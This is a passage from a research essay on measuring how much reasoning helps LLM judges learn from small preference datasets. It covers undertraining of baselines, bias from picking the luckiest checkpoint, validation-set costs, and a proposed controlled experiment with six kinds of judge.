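| Longer run | 262 | 12 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

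The longer run used fewer critiques because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training texts as a validation set. Fewer critiques would normally make a judge worse, so the extra passes most likely explain the improvement. But the evidence comes from a single split. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on 255 texts, the margins of error were about 0.02, close to the 0.023 difference between the two runs.

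The researchers' measure of how well the judge fitted its own training ratings rose from 0.20 after three passes to 0.98 after twelve. The error on new critiques kept falling, even though such a close fit often means that a model has memorised its training examples and will do badly on new ones. The fit to the training data would therefore have been a poor guide to when to stop.

Three passes over a few hundred ratings reduced the answer-only judge's error by 0.035, about four times as much as reasoning did before training. The study doesn't show which method is better, because the researchers didn't train a reasoning judge, and one trained on the same ratings might have done even better. But it does show that undertraining the answer-only baseline could easily make a reasoning judge look better by comparison. If a reasoning judge had reached an error of 0.065 on this split, it would have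 beaten the three-pass judge by 0.011 but lost to the twelve-pass judge by 0.012.

The judge may have learned partly to distrust fluent writing, which would not take many examples. On one test set, the untrained model rated 29% of the model-written critiques that experts considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. The trained judge rated none of them that high. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could learn this distrust from LMCA, because its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

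The judge kept its advantage when the researchers paraphrased the critiques, so it had not just memorised their wording. Mandarin translations were a harder test, and the judge trained for three passes did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. But on the fourth split, the judge trained for twelve passes did almost as well in Mandarin as in English. Stopping training early may have made the judge's learning look more superficial than it was.

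### The luckiest of ten checkpoints

Researchers often save several checkpoints during training and report one. If they choose the one with the highest test score, that score will usually be too high, even when all the checkpoints are equally good.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the test has 400 pairs. The standard error of each score, which measures how far it typically strays from the true accuracy by chance, is

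$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{400}} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

One checkpoint might score 73% and another 77% only because of which pairs are in the test. If the errors are independent, the best of ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, so the researchers would report about 78.3% for a judge whose true accuracy is 75%.

Checkpoints from the same run are usually similar, so their errors tend to move together. If a test happens to be easy for one, it's probably easy for the others, and this shared luck doesn't affect which one comes first. Write $s$ for the standard error, $\rho$ for the correlation between the errors and $m_k$ for the average height of the best of $k$ independent scores, in standard errors. The expected exaggeration is

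$$m_k\, s\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best of ten adds about 1.5 points instead of 3.3.

Researchers can estimate this from how often the checkpoints disagree. For two judges that are both right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.8 means that they give different verdicts on about 30 of the 400 pairs. With independent errors they would differ on about 150. If every two checkpoints disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ test pairs, the formula becomes

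$$m_k\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

The table applies it to the test with 400 pairs.

| Checkpoints to choose from | Added by luck, 150 disagreements | Added by luck, 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 3.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 30 | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |

Much of the exaggeration cancels if the researchers choose from the same number of checkpoints for both judges, but they may not. A scalar model that makes one pass over a small dataset may leave only a few checkpoints, while a long reinforcement learning run can leave dozens. Reporting the best of three checkpoints for the scalar model and the best of 30 for the reinforcement learning model would give the latter a lead of about 1.2 points even if the two were equally good judges and there were only 30 disagreements.

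The same thing happens when researchers look at test scores before choosing a learning rate, prompt, random seed or training method. Huang and colleagues reported the better of two methods for Think-J, but RewardBench is large enough to keep the effect small. If the two methods disagreed on 15% of the pairs, choosing the better one would add about 0.3 points, slightly more than Think-J's narrowest lead on the same data but far less than its widest.

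A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but the comparison is still unfair if one method gets to choose from more checkpoints than the other, because some checkpoints really are better. If the checkpoints' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points more accurate than the average, however large the test is. The other method might have improved just as much if it had also had ten checkpoints to choose from.

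### Reasoning judges are harder to measure

Picking the best checkpoint can favour the reasoning judge even when each judge has the same number of checkpoints. The reasoning judge samples its traces, so its verdict on a difficult pair can change from one run to the next. This extra randomness makes its checkpoints disagree more often, so the best of them benefits more from luck.

Suppose the answer-only checkpoints disagree on 30 of 400 pairs and the reasoning checkpoints on 60. Choosing the best of ten adds 1.5 points to the answer-only score and 2.1 to the reasoning score. The reasoning judge therefore gains a 0.6-point advantage, even though the selection procedure appears to be the same for both. Averaging over several traces would reduce this advantage but take more computation.

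### A validation set uses up labels

The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using a validation set, labelled examples that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Luck still affects the choice, but it no longer inflates the test score. A laboratory with 100,000 labels can easily spare a few thousand for this, but a team with a few hundred has to give up a large part of its potential training data.

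In the longer run on the fourth split, 81 critiques went to the validation set instead of training. Cooper and colleagues say that a rating takes an expert 5 to 15 minutes on average when the texts are short. At that rate, 81 critiques take an expert about 7 to 20 hours to rate.

A small validation set also makes mistakes. Imagine a team that has 400 labelled pairs and holds out 100. One checkpoint is truly two points better than another, and the two disagree on 7.5% of pairs. The standard error of the difference between their validation scores is

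$$\sqrt{\frac{0.075}{100}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points},$$

so the team would choose the better checkpoint only about 77% of the time. With 1,000 validation pairs it would do so about 99% of the time, but it doesn't have 1,000 pairs. Meanwhile, the judge has lost a quarter of its training data. If accuracy rises by six points each time the number of pairs quadruples, training on 300 pairs instead of 400 costs about 1.2 points. The validation set could easily cost the team more accuracy than it gains from a better choice of checkpoint.

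Researchers may be tempted to use a public benchmark to decide when to stop training. The benchmark's labels then help produce the judge, but they aren't counted as training examples. A team that trains on 1,000 labelled pairs and uses 3,000 more to choose a checkpoint has used 4,000 labels. Claiming that it needed only 1,000 would be misleading, especially if the rival method had no extra labels for choosing its checkpoint.

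Researchers sometimes use validation sets as tests too. Hong and colleagues measured Think-RM's accuracy on familiar data with the validation set of HelpSteer2. This is harmless if the set played no part in training decisions. If they had also used it to choose which of ten checkpoints to report, and the checkpoints disagreed on 15% of its 352 pairs, chance would have raised the reported accuracy by about 2.2 points. Think-RM beat the scalar model on that test by 6.0 points with two-way labels, which is too much to explain this way, but by only 1.7 points with labels that record the strength of each preference.

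### A reasoning judge can also train for too long

Undertraining is a particular risk for baselines, but stopping time is also a problem for reasoning judges. Chen and colleagues tracked a 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 through reinforcement learning, once without any teacher traces beforehand (a cold start) and once after distillation (a warm start).

In the cold-start run, the judgments grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason. Near the end, training became unstable and the reward fell sharply. The warm-start run was much smoother. The judge wrote long traces from the beginning, shortened them, then gradually lengthened them again, while its reward kept rising.

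Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the collapse. The reward curve alone can't confirm this, because it shows the judge's performance during training, not its accuracy on held-out pairs. In the cold-start run, the judge also earned one point for the right verdict and another for the right format, so its reward could have fallen because its verdicts got worse, because it stopped following the required format, or both.

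Whatever causes the collapse, the result of a cold-start run could depend heavily on when the run ends. Researchers would probably underrate the method if they tested the last checkpoint, and would get a more favourable picture from one saved shortly before the collapse. Always reporting the last checkpoint penalises whichever method is less stable, even though it treats every method the same way.

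Stopping time or checkpoint choice could affect how much of the improvement should be credited to distillation. Among the 32-billion-parameter judges, starting with teacher traces added only 0.6 points on RewardBench over reinforcement learning alone. The published curves are for the 14-billion-parameter model, so the larger cold-start run, which used no teacher traces, may have been stable. If it wasn't, part of the 0.6-point gain may come from when that run stopped. Developers who have labels but no teacher would naturally use a cold start, and those with few labels have little data for detecting a collapse.

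### More data often means more training too

When the number of passes over the data is fixed, training on a larger dataset also updates the model's weights more times, so a learning curve mixes the effects of extra data and extra training.

RM-R1's distillation stage made one pass over about 8,700 examples in batches of 128, or 68 updates. Chen and colleagues don't say how long they trained the answer-only judge on the same pairs. If they kept the same settings, it also had 68 updates, and the version trained on the full dataset had about 560. The full-dataset version scored 2.1 points higher on RewardBench, and some of that gain could have come from the extra updates instead of the extra pairs.

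More updates probably wouldn't have closed the large gap on RMB, though, because the answer-only judge's score there fell by a point with the full dataset.

ThinkPRM's results have the same ambiguity. Khalifa and colleagues trained one version for three passes over 1,000 critiques and another for one pass over 65,000. The second received about 22 times as many updates, so its better results on MATH-500 may partly reflect longer training. Training the first version for as many updates as the second would separate the effect of longer training from that of more data, although so many passes over the same 1,000 critiques might also cause overfitting.

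### What the papers report

The table summarises what the researchers report about the length of training and the choice of the final judge.

| Study | Length of training | Choice of the reported judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 | One pass of distillation; no length given for reinforcement learning | No rule given |
| Khalifa and colleagues, ThinkPRM | Three passes, or five for the 32-billion-parameter version; one pass for the rival | Fixed number of passes |
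| Hong and colleagues, Think-RM | Five passes of imitation, then reinforcement learning | One of the reported tests is a validation set |
| Huang and colleagues, Think-J | Imitation on 707 examples, then further training by one of two methods | The better of the two methods, by default |
| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | Three passes; twelve in the follow-up | Fixed number of passes; the follow-up also had a validation set |

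This evidence doesn't show that anyone picked a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Researchers who fix the number of training passes in advance can't choose a checkpoint by its test score, but they can still stop training one judge too early, as may have happened at 1,000 solutions with the judge ThinkPRM was compared with. If a paper doesn't explain how it chose checkpoints, readers can't tell whether it tried the same number for both judges.

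The size of the tests limits how much luck could have contributed. RMB has more than 25,000 items, so choosing the best of ten checkpoints that disagree on 15% of them would add only about 0.3 points by chance. RM-R1 led the answer-only judges on RMB by 5 to 7 points. Chance variation in test scores can't explain that lead, although real differences between checkpoints or training runs could explain part of it. On RewardBench, the same choice would add about 0.8 points, which is more than RM-R1's lead of half a point or less.

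Feng and colleagues' new method beat the scalar model in all 12 comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain this, but a selection rule that favoured one judge would push all 12 results in the same direction. With about 900 test pairs and the same rate of disagreement, reporting the best of ten checkpoints for one judge and a single checkpoint for the other would create a lead of about 1.4 points. That would account for most of the new method's average lead of 1.9 points on instruction following, but only about a quarter of its 5.1-point lead on mathematics.

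## What experiment would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of data?

None of the studies above trained judges with and without reasoning on the same pairs at several dataset sizes while also controlling for what a teacher adds. An experiment that did all this would train six kinds of judge from one model, such as Qwen3-8B, which can judge with its reasoning mode on or off. The labels should come from people. HelpSteer3 has about 40,500 pairs, enough to set aside 4,000 for testing and draw the training pairs from the rest. A newly collected dataset would be safer, because neither the starting model nor the teacher could have seen it.

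### Six judges from one starting model

Each judge trains on 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 pairs. The subsets are nested, so each one contains all the smaller ones. This keeps a lucky or unlucky draw at one size from distorting the shape of the curve.

| Judge | What it learns from, besides the human labels | What it does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Nothing | Gives its verdict at once |
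| Self-written traces | Its own traces | Reasons, then gives its verdict |
| Teacher's labels | The teacher's verdicts, without traces | Gives its verdict at once |
| Teacher's traces | The teacher's traces | Reasons, then gives its verdict |
| Mismatched traces | The teacher's traces about other pairs | Reasons, then gives its verdict |
| Traces in training only | The teacher's traces | Gives its verdict at once |

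All six train first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that rewards verdicts matching the human labels. If only the reasoning judges had reinforcement learning, the training method could explain their lead. If none of the judges had it, the experiment would test reasoning at its weakest. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge to compare short stories. It scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after imitating its own successful traces, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's traces, and 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

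The teacher writes eight traces for each pair without seeing the label, and the imitation stage uses one that reached the labelled verdict. If none did, the reinforcement learning stage still uses the pair, so every judge trains on the pairs that are hard for a reasoning model to explain. The same rule applies to self-written traces.

For the judge with the teacher's labels, the imitation target is the average of the human label and the share of the teacher's votes for each answer. If the annotator picked A and six of the eight traces also ended in A, the target probability for "A" is $(1+0.75)/2$, or 0.875.

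The judge that uses reasoning traces in training but not at test time is trained on every pair twice, once with an instruction to reason and once with an instruction to answer immediately. Without practice at answering immediately, it might do badly at test time just because the format was new.

### What each comparison rules out

The answer-only judge and the judge that writes its own reasoning traces are trained on the same labels, without a teacher. If the judge that reasons learns more, the difference can't come from cleaner data or a teacher's knowledge.

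A judge trained on the teacher's traces could beat the answer-only judge just because the traces contain the teacher's opinions. The judge trained on the teacher's labels gets those opinions without the explanations, so only the first judge's lead over this one measures the effect of the explanations. Ye and colleagues tried a simpler check for distillation. They asked the critic to score each response from 0 to 10 and treated its accuracy as a ceiling for any judge that learned from it. But Command R+ got only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs right, when guessing would give 50%. A pair counted as correct only if the preferred response got the higher score, so most of the errors were probably ties. A student that learned from the model's direct comparisons might do much better than this ceiling.

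Training a judge on traces swapped between pairs, as described earlier, tests whether the reasons in a trace matter. Researchers should compare this judge with one trained on matched traces after the imitation stage but before reinforcement learning, which could teach it to write relevant traces again. They should also compare it with the answer-only judge. If it does worse, learning to write irrelevant explanations has harmed it, and the comparison with matched traces exaggerates the value of good explanations.

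Le Scao and Rush (2021) used a similar control in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* They measured how many fewer training examples a classifier needs when the task is phrased as a question. They then replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, which has about 393,000 examples, the question saved about 3,500 examples, and the version with names saved nearly as many. On CB, which has only 250 examples, the question saved 90, and the version with names saved 12. The meaning of the words mattered much more on the small dataset, so the experiment should also test the mismatched traces at every dataset size.

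Using traces only in training shows whether the benefit comes from learning from them or from writing them at test time. If the judge trained this way matches the one that still reasons at test time, a developer can skip the reasoning on new pairs. If it does no better than the judge trained on the teacher's labels, the benefit depends on writing a trace for each verdict.

### Equal tuning and equal cost

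For a fair comparison, the researchers should tune each judge separately, because a learning rate or training length that suits one judge may not suit another. They should try the same number of settings for each judge, say twelve, on a separate preference dataset, then freeze the best setting for each.

Models trained on small datasets also need enough updates. Le Scao and Rush gave every model at least 250, which sometimes meant more than 100 passes over the data. Ye and colleagues used only 155 updates on 5,000 pairs, although they reported that longer training led to overfitting. Training for at least 250 updates and saving checkpoints along the way protects against both undertraining and overfitting.

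The researchers save ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each run and keep the one with the lowest loss on validation pairs. They fix this rule before testing any judge to avoid the selection bias described earlier. A fifth of each subset serves as validation data, so with a budget of 100 pairs, the researchers train a judge on 80 and use the other 20 to choose its checkpoint. Le Scao and Rush did not count validation examples toward the data budget. For one task they set aside 500, though their smallest training set had only ten examples.

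The main results should use one reasoning trace for each order of the two responses. A second set should match the answer-only judge's computation to the reasoning judge's, for example by averaging the verdicts of several copies of the answer-only judge trained with different random seeds.

### Turning two curves into a ratio

Suppose the answer-only judge's error rate after training on $n$ pairs fits the curve

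$$E(n) = 0.20 + n^{-0.4}.$$

The 0.20 is the error that no amount of data removes, perhaps because annotators disagree. The curve gives an error of 0.263 at 1,000 pairs and 0.225 at 10,000. If a reasoning judge reaches 0.225 with 1,000 pairs, its data-equivalence ratio is 10. For any other error $E$ above 0.20, the number of pairs the answer-only judge needs is

$$n = (E-0.20)^{-2.5}.$$

A reasoning judge that is better before training can produce the same ratio without learning any faster. The table compares two hypothetical reasoning judges. One learns as much from each pair as the answer-only judge learns from ten. The other starts 3.8 points ahead of the answer-only judge and keeps exactly that lead during training.

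| Training pairs | Error, answer-only | Error, each pair worth ten | Error, head start only | Apparent ratio, head start only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.8% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 2 |
| 300 | 30.2% | 24.1% | 26.4% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 26.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 24.1% | 21.6% | 20.3% | about 900 |
| 10,000 | 22.5% | 21.0% | 18.7% | no limit |

The two reasoning judges perform the same at 1,000 pairs, so a study at that size alone couldn't distinguish them. With more pairs, the answer-only curve is almost flat, so the initial advantage looks like an enormous reduction in the data needed.

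The researchers therefore need to subtract the head start that reasoning gives the untrained model, as in the difference-in-differences calculation. The ratio is then 1 at every size for the judge with only a head start. The researchers should also publish the unadjusted ratio, since a developer benefits from a head start wherever it comes from.

Ratios are also very sensitive to small measurement errors. On this curve, a reasoning judge with an error of 23.5% at 1,000 pairs has a ratio of about 4, while one with an error of 21.5% has a ratio of about 36. Ratios from real curves are even less certain, because researchers have to estimate the floor and the slope from the same few points. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fits 492 learning curves for small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, and estimates how many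 examples it takes to get half of the total improvement. For 143 of the 424 curves that weren't flat, the 95% interval for this number spanned more than a factor of ten.

Le Scao and Rush join the measured points with straight lines instead of fitting a formula. Within the range of accuracies that both methods reached, they measure the average horizontal distance between the curves, which is the average number of examples saved. With dataset size on a logarithmic scale, the same calculation gives an average ratio between dataset sizes. This approach never extrapolates beyond the largest dataset, but it gives no result if one judge's worst score is better than the other's best.

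### ResponseRank's learning curves

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports carefully measured curves for preference data, although none of its models reasons. Its method trains a scalar reward model on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. It ranks comparisons by a sign of strength, such as how much the annotators agreed, and trains the model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences.

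The experiment used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten dataset sizes. It included 30 runs at each size, each with a different split that held out 2,000 pairs for testing. Without ties, the full training set had about 5,800 pairs. The table shows some of the average scores on RewardBench 2.

| Share of the training pairs | Ordinary scalar model | ResponseRank, using agreement | Difference |
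|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2 | 30.0 | −3.2 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 49.5 | +3.3 |
| 70% | 49.0 | 53.1 | +4.1 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 55.6 | +3.0 |

ResponseRank slightly exceeded the ordinary model's final score with 70% of the pairs, so the paper reports that it needs about 30% fewer pairs. But with a tenth of the pairs, or roughly 580, it did worse than the ordinary model. A method that is more data-efficient by the usual measure can therefore still be the wrong choice for a small dataset.

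The saving also depends on what counts as data. The ordinary model used one person's judgement of each pair, while ResponseRank's measure of agreement used all four people's judgements. ResponseRank therefore needed about 2.8 times as many judgements as the ordinary model to reach the same score. Counting only preference pairs similarly leaves out the teacher's traces.

On held-out MultiPref pairs, the ratio depends heavily on training length. With three passes over the data, the ordinary model never scored above 71.9%, and ResponseRank beat that with a tenth of the pairs, so the ratio is at least 10. With two passes, the ordinary model reached 74.2%, which ResponseRank matched with about a fifth of the pairs, so the ratio is about 5. Kaufmann and colleagues chose their settings partly by scores on RewardBench 2, where three passes worked better than two, and used the same settings for every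 method.

They also tried random strength rankings. These still raised accuracy on MultiPref from 70.9%, the ordinary model's result after three passes, to 72.2%, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 47.7. Part of the method's benefit on familiar data may therefore not come from the information it adds. Mismatched traces would test the same possibility for reasoning judges.

### How many test pairs and training runs?

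When two judges take the same test, only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. Write $d$ for the share of such pairs and $\Delta$ for the true gap in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

pairs. If the judges differ on 10% of pairs, detecting a two-point gap takes about 1,960. On a test of that size, one judge would be right alone on about 118 pairs and the other on about 78. If they differ on 20%, the test needs about 3,920 pairs. JudgeBench has 350.

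Testing the claim that reasoning helps most when data are scarce requires a larger test, because it means measuring how the gap between the judges with and without reasoning changes from small to large datasets. The gap at each dataset size has its own sampling error, so detecting a two-point change takes roughly twice as many pairs as detecting a two-point gap. The proposed 4,000 pairs would be enough if the judges differ on 10% of them at both dataset sizes.

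A larger test doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $s$ points, detecting a two-point gap between two judges takes about

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{2^2}$$

runs of each. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary model's accuracy on MultiPref had a standard deviation of 2.2 points with a tenth of the data and 1.4 with all of it. These figures imply 19 runs and 8 runs. The proposed experiment could therefore use 20 different nested series of subsets for the three smaller sizes and 8 for the two larger ones, with a new random seed for each run. That makes 76 runs for each judge and 456 in total.

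Fewer might be enough, because all six judges train on the same subsets and share a test set, so some of the random variation cancels out when they are compared. But judges trained on only 100 pairs may vary much more than those in Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment.

### The closest published designs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to part of this design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on about 164,000 examples rated by gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model. They also tested the models before training and used validation data to choose how long to train each kind of judge.

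Before training, the judges that reasoned generally agreed better with gpt-oss-120b than the answer-only judges did. After training, the difference was much smaller, so the answer-only judges had gained more, even though the reasoning judges had also imitated gpt-oss-120b's traces, which record how it reached its ratings. But the study used one very large training set, so it doesn't show what would happen with a few hundred examples.

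Raychev and colleagues compared reasoning and answer-only judges at five model sizes on about 21,800 pairs of stories. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but only they were trained with reinforcement learning, and Raychev and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

They also reported that the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose during training from 59.7% to 64.5% after 100 steps and 82.3% after 300. Each step used 16 examples, so accuracy rose about five points over the first 1,600 examples and about 18 over the next 3,200. Reinforcement learning might need thousands of labels to work well. It might equally need hundreds of steps, which could reuse the same 1,600 examples. Training for enough steps on each of the nested subsets would distinguish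 between these explanations.

When judges were used to train chatbots, answer-only judges produced the higher-rated chatbot in seven of Raychev and colleagues' eight comparisons, while reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In each study, the better judges worked like the model that supplied the labels and rated the chatbots, which gave only answers in Raychev and colleagues' study and reasoned first in Liu and colleagues'. Two studies are too few to establish that this match caused the results, but human labels would keep the possible bias out of the experiment.
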